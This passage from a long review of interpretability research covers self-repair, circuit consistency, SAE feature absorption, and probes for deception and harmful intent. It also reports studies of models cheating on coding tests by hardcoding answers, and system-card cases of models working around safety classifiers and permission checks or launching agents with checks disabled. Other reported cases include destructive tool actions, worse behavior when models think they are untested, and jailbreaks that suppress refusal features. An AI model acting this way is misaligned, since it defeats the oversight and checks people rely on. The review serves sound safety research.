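where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the statement in the prompt. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information about which statement it is, and −1 substitutes the partner's value.

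On this scale, standard ablations can reverse or strengthen a signal instead of deleting it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 4. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2, which reverses the signal at twice its normal strength. On the false statement, Δ is 4 and the dose is +2, so zero ablation doubles the signal that the statement is false. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set is balanced, but the dose can be far from 0 for pairs with little contrast, and its magnitude reached 5.1 in these experiments. With resample ablation, the dose depends on whether the replacement comes from a true or a false statement.

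The researchers then measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict at different doses. To do this, they gave the component the value it would have on the partner statement and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. Their law for this contribution, E, is

E = own + gain × dose

The first term is what the component contributes independently of the core's signal, and the gain is how strongly it responds to that signal. For example, an invented neuron with an independent contribution of 0.5 and a gain of −2 contributes −1.5 in the intact model, where the dose is 1, so it pushes against the correct verdict. It contributes 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 2.5 at a dose of −1. The neuron follows the same rule at every dose, but someone who compared only the intact model with a neutral ablation would see its contribution rise from −1.5 to 0.5 and might report that a backup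 had switched on.

Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative gain counterweights and those with a positive gain relays. Of the 81 neurons and other directions they tested downstream of the core, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. A typical strong counterweight, a neuron in Gemma-2-9B, had an average own contribution of about −0.22 and a gain of −0.73, so its contribution rose from −0.94 in the intact model to 0.51 when the core was reversed.

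The shape of the response is the main evidence against a switch. If a backup activated only when the signal was lost, the response would stay flat at first and then jump. Instead, lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91% of the variation at the held-out doses of ½ and −½. This supports a gradual response, but not necessarily a straight line. A quadratic curve fitted the held-out doses about six times better by the researchers' measure of error, and the response leveled off beyond a dose of −1. The linear law is therefore an approximation that holds between the two natural values of the core, and some ordinary ablations fall outside that range.

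### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the test to the circuit where researchers first found backups. They reversed two of the name movers in GPT-2 small and measured the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative gains. Five of those seven were backup name movers, and the other two backup name movers in those layers barely responded.

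A head that suppresses names the model is already about to predict had by far the largest gain, −0.89. The gains of the seven backups add up to only −0.32. Much of the apparent compensation in this circuit may therefore come from that head suppressing the name less, with a smaller part from heads that help copy the name.

In July, Gong and colleagues described the backups as dormant and proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. Their method therefore ablates each head with and without the name movers in place, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. In the OR gate, ablating B has no effect while A is present but removes all the agreement once A is gone, so B would rank highly. The method placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time,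 compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Adding its top eight heads to the incomplete circuit also reduced the difference between how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers, from 0.47 to 0.24.

This method works well in GPT-2 small, but it can't determine whether a backup was dormant. For example, a head whose own contribution is 0.3 and whose gain is −0.1 contributes 0.2 in the intact model and 0.3 at a dose of 0, so its effect grows even though it was always active. The known backups were not completely dormant either, since their combined direct contribution was 0.57 before the ablation. Tests on other behaviors were less decisive. The growth in a head's effect agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

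The distinction matters for claims about where a behavior is located. If B is a true backup, an explanation that includes only A omits a second way of producing the behavior. If B is a counterweight, the explanation may be right about what promotes the behavior but omit something that suppresses it. Either can produce a high completeness score after an ablation, so a high score doesn't prove that a rival circuit exists. In both cases part of the behavior survives, which is a problem for anyone who wants to delete it.

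The dose law leaves much of self-repair unexplained. Ahmad and colleagues tested only true/false verdicts at a single token and one small circuit, and they chose most of their components because they promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. The proportion of counterweights could be quite different elsewhere. A component's alignment with the core in the model's weights helped predict the size of its gain but not its sign, and it is unclear why training produces components that oppose the correct answer. The researchers also accept that their results do not rule out true backups, which would have almost no gain in the intact model and activate only after an ablation.

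### Redundancy among features

The evidence so far concerns heads, neurons and principal components. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated SAE features in Geneformer, a model that processes gene activity in cells instead of text. Ablating two features from the same biological pathway together had about 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three had 59%. Only seven of 5,000 measured effects on later features were larger than the sum.

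Backups make the joint effect of ablating two features larger than the sum of their separate effects, but Kendiukhov uses "redundancy" for joint effects smaller than the sum. If either A or B is enough to produce a behavior (an OR gate), ablating one has no effect and ablating both removes the behavior, so the joint effect is larger than the sum. If the behavior needs both (an AND gate), ablating either one removes it and ablating the other adds nothing, so the joint effect is half the sum. AND gates would therefore produce the same shortage of larger joint effects that Kendiukhov takes as a sign that the model has no gates requiring several features at once. The joint effect could also be smaller because the features carry overlapping information, or because their targets have little left to lose after the first ablation, but none of these explanations makes one feature a backup for another.

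Jain and colleagues use "redundant" in the same way for pairs of attention heads. One pair they call redundant had a joint effect of 0.24 times the sum of the heads' separate effects. Another pair, which they describe as cooperating, had a ratio of 1.74, which is closer to what backups would give but still weak evidence of backup. They measured the effects by KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change, so two equal heads whose contributions added together would have a ratio of about 2.

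Some sets of features in language models clearly lack an adequate backup. For example, Marks and colleagues found a few SAE features that are necessary for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M.

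## Whether the same features recur across examples and belong to one behavior

Even if a model needs a set of features for a behavior and has no backup for them, those features may be a poor candidate for the behavior's location. Suppose a model needs ten features to agree with a user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It might use ten different features to agree with another user who says that whales are fish, and a monitor that tracked only the original ten would miss it. Or the model might need the same ten features to add numbers, so deleting them to stop the sycophancy would also leave it unable to add.

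In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) propose two further conditions. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same units recur across examples of a task. It is specific if it differs meaningfully from the circuits of unrelated tasks.

### Circuits of components and of neurons

Li and Subramani tested both conditions on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every unit in the model and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They ran this procedure once with attention heads and whole MLP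 blocks ("components") as the units, and once with single MLP neurons.

Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure necessity, the researchers set the task's circuit to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples. As a control, they removed randomly chosen units of the same number and type from the rest of the model:

necessity = (accuracy without the control units − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

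The specificity gap is the damage to a task from removing its own circuit, minus the average damage from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits. If removing the addition circuit lowers the model's accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5 points.

| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse (%) | Average necessity | Average specificity gap (points) |
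|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4 | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The component circuits are consistent but not specific, while the neuron circuits are specific but not consistent. Mean ablation gave the same pattern.

The component circuits lack specificity because they share most of their MLP blocks, which was hard to avoid at this circuit size. Under EAP-IG, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks of Llama-3.2-3B and 24 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. The models could do few tasks without those blocks, and too few blocks remain outside the circuit to form a control of the same size and type. The result is therefore better evidence that MLP blocks are too coarse a unit than that tasks lack mechanisms of their own. Addition probably has its own mechanism. When the researchers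 removed only the components in its circuit and not in another task's, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

The low reuse of neurons also depends partly on the size of the circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, an example's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, so if only the same 900 recurred, reuse would be below 4% even if those 900 accounted for most of the behavior. The necessity scores suggest that the recurring neurons do matter. But reuse was much lower for neurons than for components at every circuit size tested, and almost no neurons appeared in 85% of the examples, so even the set of recurring neurons changes a good deal from one example to the next.

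### Disagreement between attribution methods

The contrast between components and neurons appears with both scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, but the methods differ in which units they place in a circuit. Their scores for components on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

The component circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' neuron circuits overlapped by just 0.16, but neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions.

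Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because the methods measure different things. Li and Subramani set up RelP to estimate the effect of copying clean values into the corrupted run, while EAP-IG averages over inputs between the two runs. The two methods can therefore pick out different parts of the same mechanism, as with OR and AND gates. A team that reports only one method's list would still be wrong to present it as the list of units the task uses.

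### SAE features in Gemma 2 2B

SAE features might do better, since they are meant to separate concepts that neurons mix together. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with an SAE after each of the 26 layers, about 426,000 features in total, and held the error nodes at their original values.

The results for feature circuits were similar to those for neuron circuits. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while component reuse was at least 91% on every task. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gap, measured this time as a percentage of the model's original accuracy, was 28.3% for features and 29.7% for neurons.

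The average feature circuit had 226 features, about a tenth of the 2,242 neurons in the average neuron circuit. Part of this difference comes from the selection procedure. The researchers took the top 10% of all neurons, but only the top 10% of the features whose activity differed between the clean and corrupted prompts, a pool of roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features per example. The result is still notable because removing so few features did as much damage as removing the neurons, even though the error nodes, which held up to 53% of the variance in one late layer, stayed in place.

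On the Mary and John task, removing all 256 features in the circuit, which recurred across examples, left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani removed the top 10% of features for each example, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats. A drop of 12 nats divides the probability by about 160,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, which hardly changes, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

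This is a plausible reading, but the two ablations aren't closely matched. One removed 256 features and the other at least a thousand. The outcomes are also on different scales, because the right name can remain the model's first choice while its probability falls. And the shared features might help to select the name even if other features can compensate when they're removed. A better test would remove equal numbers of shared and unshared features and measure the name's log-probability both times. The experiment does show that a feature can be present in most examples of a behavior without being necessary for it.

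### Feature absorption

Features can also vary between examples because of how the SAE learned them, even if the model does the same thing every time. Let the perpendicular unit vectors s and w be the directions for "starts with S" and the word "short". The model's activation is s on "snake" and s + w on "short". If the SAE's dictionary contains s and w, both features are active on "short", with a total activity of 2. If it contains s and (s + w)/√2 instead, only the second feature needs to be active on "short", with an activity of about 1.41.

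Both dictionaries reproduce the activations exactly, but training for sparsity favors the one that needs only one feature for "short". In that dictionary, feature s is active on "snake" and other words that start with S, so a researcher would label it "starts with S", even though it is inactive on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*, because the feature for "short" has absorbed part of the general one.

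Chanin and colleagues found feature absorption in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where the feature for "short" also carried the "starts with S" direction. Ablating this feature made the model much less able to tell that the word starts with S, but the ablation had no significant effect if they first removed that direction from the feature. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They warned that it could make circuits much larger than expected, since each exception needs its own feature.

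Absorption would make a circuit look inconsistent even if the model used the same direction for every word starting with S. But absorption is probably not the main reason Li and Subramani found low reuse. Neurons recurred even less than sparse features, and absorption can't affect neurons because they don't come from a sparse dictionary. Dictionaries four times as wide, which should have more absorption, gave the same reuse on two of the three tasks and only slightly less on the third, addition.

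Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) reduced absorption in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* by training several nested dictionaries at once. The smaller dictionaries had to reconstruct the activation without the more specialized features in the larger ones. On a first-letter test, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE with the same number of active features, while the variance explained was only slightly lower, at 70% instead of 72%. But *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that this design worsens another problem, because a dictionary with too few features tends to mix correlated ones. Giving the nested dictionaries different weights in training reduced the conflict between the two problems.

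A different kind of collapse can happen when several related concepts are active together. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider k concepts, such as kinds of fruit, with directions v + αrᵢ. Here v is the direction they share, rᵢ is what distinguishes concept i, and α is the size of that distinct part. Let λ be the penalty for each active feature. Separate features for all k concepts cost λk and leave no error. A single "fruit" feature costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

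λ > α²k / (k − 1)

If α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two kinds of fruit and 0.33 for four. With only one active concept, no penalty is high enough to make a dictionary lose the specific features. The formula therefore predicts when that loss will happen, but doesn't explain why a general feature doesn't activate on a word like "short".

Features also fail to activate on relevant examples where no absorbing feature has been identified. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts similar to those that activate a given feature, then checked whether the feature activated on them. In an SAE with a million features, 82 of 1,347 highly interpretable features activated on at most half of the new texts. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that did not activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, almost the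 same share as for texts that did.

Most of these features were fairly reliable, but someone who reads only the examples that activate a "harmful request" feature can't tell whether it is one of the exceptions. Average reliability fell as dictionaries grew, including for the nested design. Tian and colleagues tested only features that were active fairly often, so their results don't cover rare ones.

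Small changes in wording can switch features off. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the features active on a noun in sentences like "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60% of the noun's features, even though the noun still named the same kind of object. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because SAEs with the nested design showed much the same pattern. In the middle layers, around 60% of the features that switched off when one adjective was added had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used some of their information.

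### One algorithm with changing content

Those who think features locate a behavior can reply that a model *should* use different features for different examples. To finish a sentence about two people, the model may always use the same algorithm, copying the name that occurs only once, but it needs a feature for Mary in one sentence and a feature for Frodo in another. The attribution method also exaggerates how much the features change across examples, because it scores only features that differ between the two prompts, and on this task the prompts differ in the roles of the two names.

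Some evidence supports this reply. On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with little overlap carried out the same computation. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives an example of many features that belong to one structure. Mistral-7B represents the months as points on a ring, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. In an ordinary SAE, twelve features dominated the representation of the months, so January and June can activate different features. When Dalili and Mahdavi trained an SAE whose units were groups of directions, two groups dominated, and one of them contained the whole ring. Their method also reduced absorption, but its reconstructions were less accurate.

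*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) used graphs to trace how models come to represent concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. The graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but the most predictive features appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The study calls these features a shared core, which may be right, but a random feature is a low standard for comparison. If a random feature appeared in 1% of the graphs, a feature that appeared six times as often would still be missing from 94%.

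The differences between tasks give the reply mixed support. Across the five models, neuron circuits recurred more on Boolean logic than on most other tasks, as expected for a task that uses only five words ("true", "false", "and", "or" and "not"). Among the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, however, Boolean logic had some of the lowest reuse, and addition, where the numbers change from example to example, had the highest. The Gemma result isn't decisive, because the model did little better than chance on Boolean logic and may have had no consistent method for it.

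Low reuse could also mean that the model uses several algorithms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual search can't reveal this, because it returns one circuit for the whole task. Sycophancy may be an example if agreeing out of warmth and agreeing to avoid conflict have separate mechanisms.

Swapping activations between examples, as in the copying experiments, can help tell these possibilities apart. Suppose a team thinks a model first represents the user's claim and then endorses it, whatever the claim is. The team could replace the features that represent "Sydney is the capital of Australia" with those for "whales are fish". If the model then endorses the claim about whales, the same later steps can probably handle both claims. If it doesn't, the team may have found two mechanisms, or may have moved the wrong features.

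If the reply is correct, the team can claim only that the ten features from the Sydney prompt locate one instance of the behavior. The part that stays the same across prompts might be an attention head that also serves other tasks. To monitor the behavior, the team would need a rule for finding the relevant features on each new prompt, and the dictionary would have to contain a feature for each new mistake a user makes.

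## How much safety-relevant behavior a sufficient explanation misses

A team that used ten features to monitor sycophancy would want to know how much sycophancy it would miss. That share depends on what the team counts, so there is no single percentage.

Suppose a model does something dangerous on 10 of 10,000 prompts. An explanation that correctly predicts the model's output on all the other prompts is 99.9% accurate, even if it is wrong on every one of those 10.

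The percentage for the same failure depends on what the team measures. Suppose each output has a score, such as a logit difference, whose variance over all the prompts is 4, and the explanation's score is off by 10 on each dangerous prompt. The average squared error is then 10 × 10² / 10,000 = 0.1, or 2.5% of the variance. Suppose also that the dangerous behavior depends on a direction that has 1% of the variance in the model's activations and that the explanation leaves out, and that the model has one mechanism for ordinary prompts and another for the dangerous ones.

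| What the team counts | Share missed (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.1 |
| Variance in the activations | 1 |
| Variance in the output score | 2.5 |
| Mechanisms | 50 |
| Dangerous prompts | 100 |

All five figures are correct, but only the last one tells the team how the explanation does when it matters.

On artificial data with known directions, most of the SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tried missed about 29% of the variance but over 90% of the directions. Nobody can calculate the share of a language model's mechanisms that an explanation misses, because nobody has a full list of them.

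In November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, proposed three measures of how complete an explanation is. One is the share of activation variance that it leaves unexplained. Another applies when a reconstruction replaces an activation:

loss recovery = (loss with reconstruction − loss with ablation) / (original loss − loss with ablation)

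Loss recovery depends on the ablation used as the baseline. For example, if the original loss is 2 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.5, loss recovery is 95% when zero ablation raises the loss to 12, but 80% when mean ablation raises it to 4.5.

The third measure, behavioral coverage, is the share of prompts on which altering the chosen components changes the behavior by at least a set amount. Because it counts prompts, it is closer to what a safety team needs. But a component can have a large effect without being the whole cause, so an explanation could have 100% coverage and still omit a second mechanism that operates on every prompt.

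Some real misbehavior is rarer than in the example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases from internal use in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. An explanation that failed on all of them could still be right on more than 99.99% of completions. A random sample of 1,000 completions would have less than a 10% chance of including any of them.

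### How much of a deception signal an SAE keeps

Researchers can measure directly how much of one internal signal an SAE preserves. They often look for deception with a linear probe, which multiplies an activation x by a fixed list of weights w. The result is the probe's margin, and its sign determines the prediction. Because an activation equals its reconstruction plus the error, the margin has the same two parts:

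w·x = w·x̂ + w·ε(x)

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues took a deception probe that another team had released for Qwen3-8B and measured how much of its margin came from the SAE's reconstruction and how much from the error. They ran the probe on correct programs and on programs that cheat by hardcoding the answers to the visible tests. Of the 3.84 margin on the original activations, only 1.00 (26%) came from the reconstruction, and 2.84 (74%) came from the error.

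They then selected the features that contributed most to the margin and ablated the top 50. This flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions when it was applied to the reconstruction, but 2.1% when it was applied to the original activation. On the original activation, ablating 100 features raised the share of flipped predictions only to 4.5%, and ablating more brought it back to around 2%.

Suppose an ablation lowers both margins by 1.2. The reconstruction's margin falls from 1.00 to −0.20, so the prediction flips, but the full margin falls from 3.84 to 2.64 and the prediction stays the same. A team that tested only the reconstruction would wrongly conclude that the probe depends on those features.

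These figures measure a probe's signal, and the model may not use the direction that the probe reads. They therefore don't show that 74% of Qwen's cheating happens outside the SAE's features. The experiment also covered only one probe, one layer and one SAE. Tiwari and colleagues treat the result as a warning to check that a signal is present in the features before drawing conclusions from ablating them.

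Their main experiment shows how far a probe's output can diverge from a model's behavior. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to judge factual statements incorrectly, and studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They ranked SAE features twice, once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Then they ablated 16 features at a time.

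| Features ablated | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's margin | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

The features closest to the probe's direction moved the probe three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Even removing the probe's whole direction changed only 18.1% of answers, so a nearly perfect probe can read a signal that by itself determines few of the model's answers.

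The changed answers did not make the model more honest either. In a run with 800 statements, ablating the features high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features controlled a bias towards answering "true", so a team that counted every changed answer as a removed deception would have badly misjudged the result.

### Sparse and dense probes for harmful intent

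If SAEs discard part of a safety-relevant signal, a probe limited to SAE features may miss cases that a dense probe, which reads the whole activation, would catch. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training probes on about 4,000 prompts to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. They evaluated the probes on similar prompts and on 3,850 prompts from different sources. The prompts from different sources included kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous prompt.

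They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The dense probe scored 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data properly. A probe using about 20 features fit it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

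Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the SAE's full reconstructions. These did worse than probes on the original activations, by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With an SAE that the team had fine-tuned on chat data, the loss on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039. A test on familiar prompts alone would therefore have shown almost no loss of relevant information, even though the loss was more than 20 times as large on the kind of prompt an attacker might invent.

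SAEs did help the researchers clean their data. A feature for question marks separated the two classes unusually well, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The dense probes benefited from this correction too, so the comparison may favor them slightly. Smith and colleagues nevertheless made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, citing this result along with other disappointing ones.

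Marks, lead author on the sparse feature circuits study, objected that sparse probes don't test whether an SAE is complete. Even with a perfect SAE, a probe limited to a few features might not generalize better than a dense one. Marks thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. This is a good objection to conclusions from the sparse probes, but it doesn't explain why probes on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse, since those could use every feature.

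Marks would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a probe may use, as in the SHIFT experiment on professors and nurses. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well on that task. SHIFT's success is therefore less impressive than it first appeared, because deleting words doesn't require an SAE.

Another reader of the DeepMind post pointed out that the labels reflect people's idea of harmful intent, while an SAE might have found the model's slightly different representation of it. That representation could predict the model's refusals better, even if it matches the labels less well. Testing this would require predicting the model's behavior instead of the labels.

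Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAE probes sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of other methods didn't consistently improve the results. A related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is for probing.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026) is more favorable to SAEs. It compares probes on SAE features with probes on dense activations for detecting several types of lie in Gemma 2 27B. The two did about equally well, although the dense probes were slightly ahead overall. SAE features improved some probes in a setting where deception overlaps with other safety-related signals. The comparison used a single layer and a different task from DeepMind's, so it weakens the earlier result but doesn't refute it.

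Dense probes also miss some cases. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that they can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In the toy code where 1 means French, −1 means a dog and 0 means neither, a probe trained without any French texts about dogs could learn to label a text French if its number is above 0.5. It would then miss a French text about a dog, because 1 and −1 add up to 0. A monitor for harmful requests could likewise miss a request that combines concepts that never occurred together in the monitor's training data.

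### Safety features that an input suppresses

The DeepMind probes had access to every active feature, but about 99% of features are inactive on any one prompt, and some of those can matter too. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for a feature to be inactive. The input may not drive it at all, or the input may drive it while other active features suppress it.

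Suppose a model complies with a harmful request that adds 3 to the input of a feature that promotes refusal, while other features subtract 4. The total is −1, so the refusal feature's activity is zero, because activity can't be negative. A feature for musicians that receives no input also has zero activity. A list of active features would omit both, though only the refusal feature helps explain why the model complied.

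Swain and Dutta found features in five models that contributed to refusals. When they switched off individual features of this kind, the models complied with some requests they had previously refused. Successful jailbreaks tended to increase the suppression of such features and reduce their activity. This fits two other findings. Assogba and colleagues found that jailbreaks weakened the features most relevant to their defense, and OpenAI found that restoring helpful assistant features suppresses emergent misalignment.

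An attribution graph could have a perfect replacement score, with no influence from error nodes, and still leave out the refusal feature, because inactive features contribute nothing to the graph. A researcher could find the feature by comparing the jailbreak with a version of the same request that the model refused. The feature would be active in the refused version and weak or absent in the jailbreak.

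This evidence doesn't show what share of jailbreaks depends on suppression. Swain and Dutta's method starts from features that are more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones, so it could miss safety features that are rarely active. The features also come from transcoders, which only approximate the model's computation.

### What system cards report

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a result from the model's system card, in which Anthropic describes the tests it ran. Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of the idea that it was being evaluated. Misaligned behavior increased modestly in some tests, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system prompt, while the effects on other evaluations were limited.

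Anthropic's two possible explanations are that the model behaves worse when it doesn't think it is in a test, or that noticing a possible test is part of how it recognizes misuse. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret because steering made the model mention being tested less often but had less influence on its unspoken awareness. If much of that awareness remained, removing all of it might have had a larger effect.

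The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers destructive actions that the model took while using software tools. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an outside summary of the card, reports that steering with directions for positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering with directions for negative emotions reduced them. This shows that the directions can influence the behavior, but not what share of it they cause when nobody is steering the model.

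Stronger steering can reverse a feature's effect. *White-Box Interpretability* describes features for transgressive actions that promote those actions when steered at moderate strength but lead the model to refuse at high strength. A team that tested only one strength could find that these features cause misbehavior, prevent it, or have no net effect. According to the summary, the SAEs may also be too small to capture every relevant feature, and a feature's effects can change as training continues.

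Anthropic also used SAE features to monitor the training of Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, another part of the outside summary, an automated system flagged transcripts with exceptionally high activity in features for concepts such as deception, and this turned up several worrying episodes. To learn how many episodes the system missed, someone would have to look for misbehavior in the transcripts it did not flag.

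### The claim that circuits explain 60 to 80% of behavior

Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of "behavioural variance". This does not necessarily mean that a typical explanation misses 20 to 40% of a model's dangerous behavior.

The survey doesn't support that inference. Barez and colleagues cite no study for the range, and the passage doesn't define behavioral variance. Their list of measures includes unexplained variance, but in activations rather than behavior. If they mean faithfulness, published scores vary much more widely than that range. The circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand scored 0.21, while the neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found scored nearly perfectly. For the Mary and John circuit, Miller and colleagues got scores below 0% and above 100% by changing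 the test.

Even a well-supported average wouldn't show how much dangerous behavior an explanation misses. In the example with 10,000 prompts, the explanation accounts for 97.5% of the variance in the output score but fails on every dangerous prompt. Another explanation might account for only 60% of the variance but make all its errors on harmless prompts.

The survey's detailed discussion is much more cautious than this figure. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit sufficient on test examples may omit edge cases and redundant pathways. They also recommend that researchers state which behaviors, features or computations they examined. A team that checked only the connections in the top 10% by attribution score should say that it found no deception circuit among those connections, not that the model has none.

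### What a usable estimate would need

To estimate how much dangerous behavior an explanation misses, researchers first need to define a set of dangerous cases. For sycophancy, they would have to decide whether to count a model that agrees with a false claim, one that avoids correcting it, and one that praises bad work. They would then report the share of these cases on which the explanation fails, separately from its performance on ordinary prompts. Otherwise, ordinary prompts could dilute the failure rate, as they did in the 99.9% figure. Researchers should measure the model's behavior directly, since a probe's reading can change when the behavior does not.

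The test set needs enough dangerous cases to put a useful upper limit on how often an explanation fails. If an explanation succeeds on all of 300 randomly chosen dangerous cases, researchers can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 1% of such cases. But when a behavior occurs in one completion out of 10,000, collecting 300 examples at random would take about 3 million completions. Researchers would therefore have to search for rare inputs, for instance by using incidents from monitoring or by looking for the prompts on which an explanation does worst. The 1% limit would not automatically apply to cases found this way, or to new kinds of attack, because neither is a random sample of the cases that occur in use.

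Finally, the estimate should count behavior that depends on error nodes as unexplained. Suppose the chosen features reproduce a dangerous behavior on 950 of 1,000 prompts when the error nodes stay in place, but on only 620 when researchers ablate them. The team should report the behavior as unexplained on 38% of the prompts instead of 5%. Some of the difference may come from general damage, since removing the error nodes can disrupt a model even when the chosen features are right. Running the same ablation on harmless prompts would help show how much, but the 330 prompts that depend on the error nodes should count as unexplained until someone can say what those nodes contribute.
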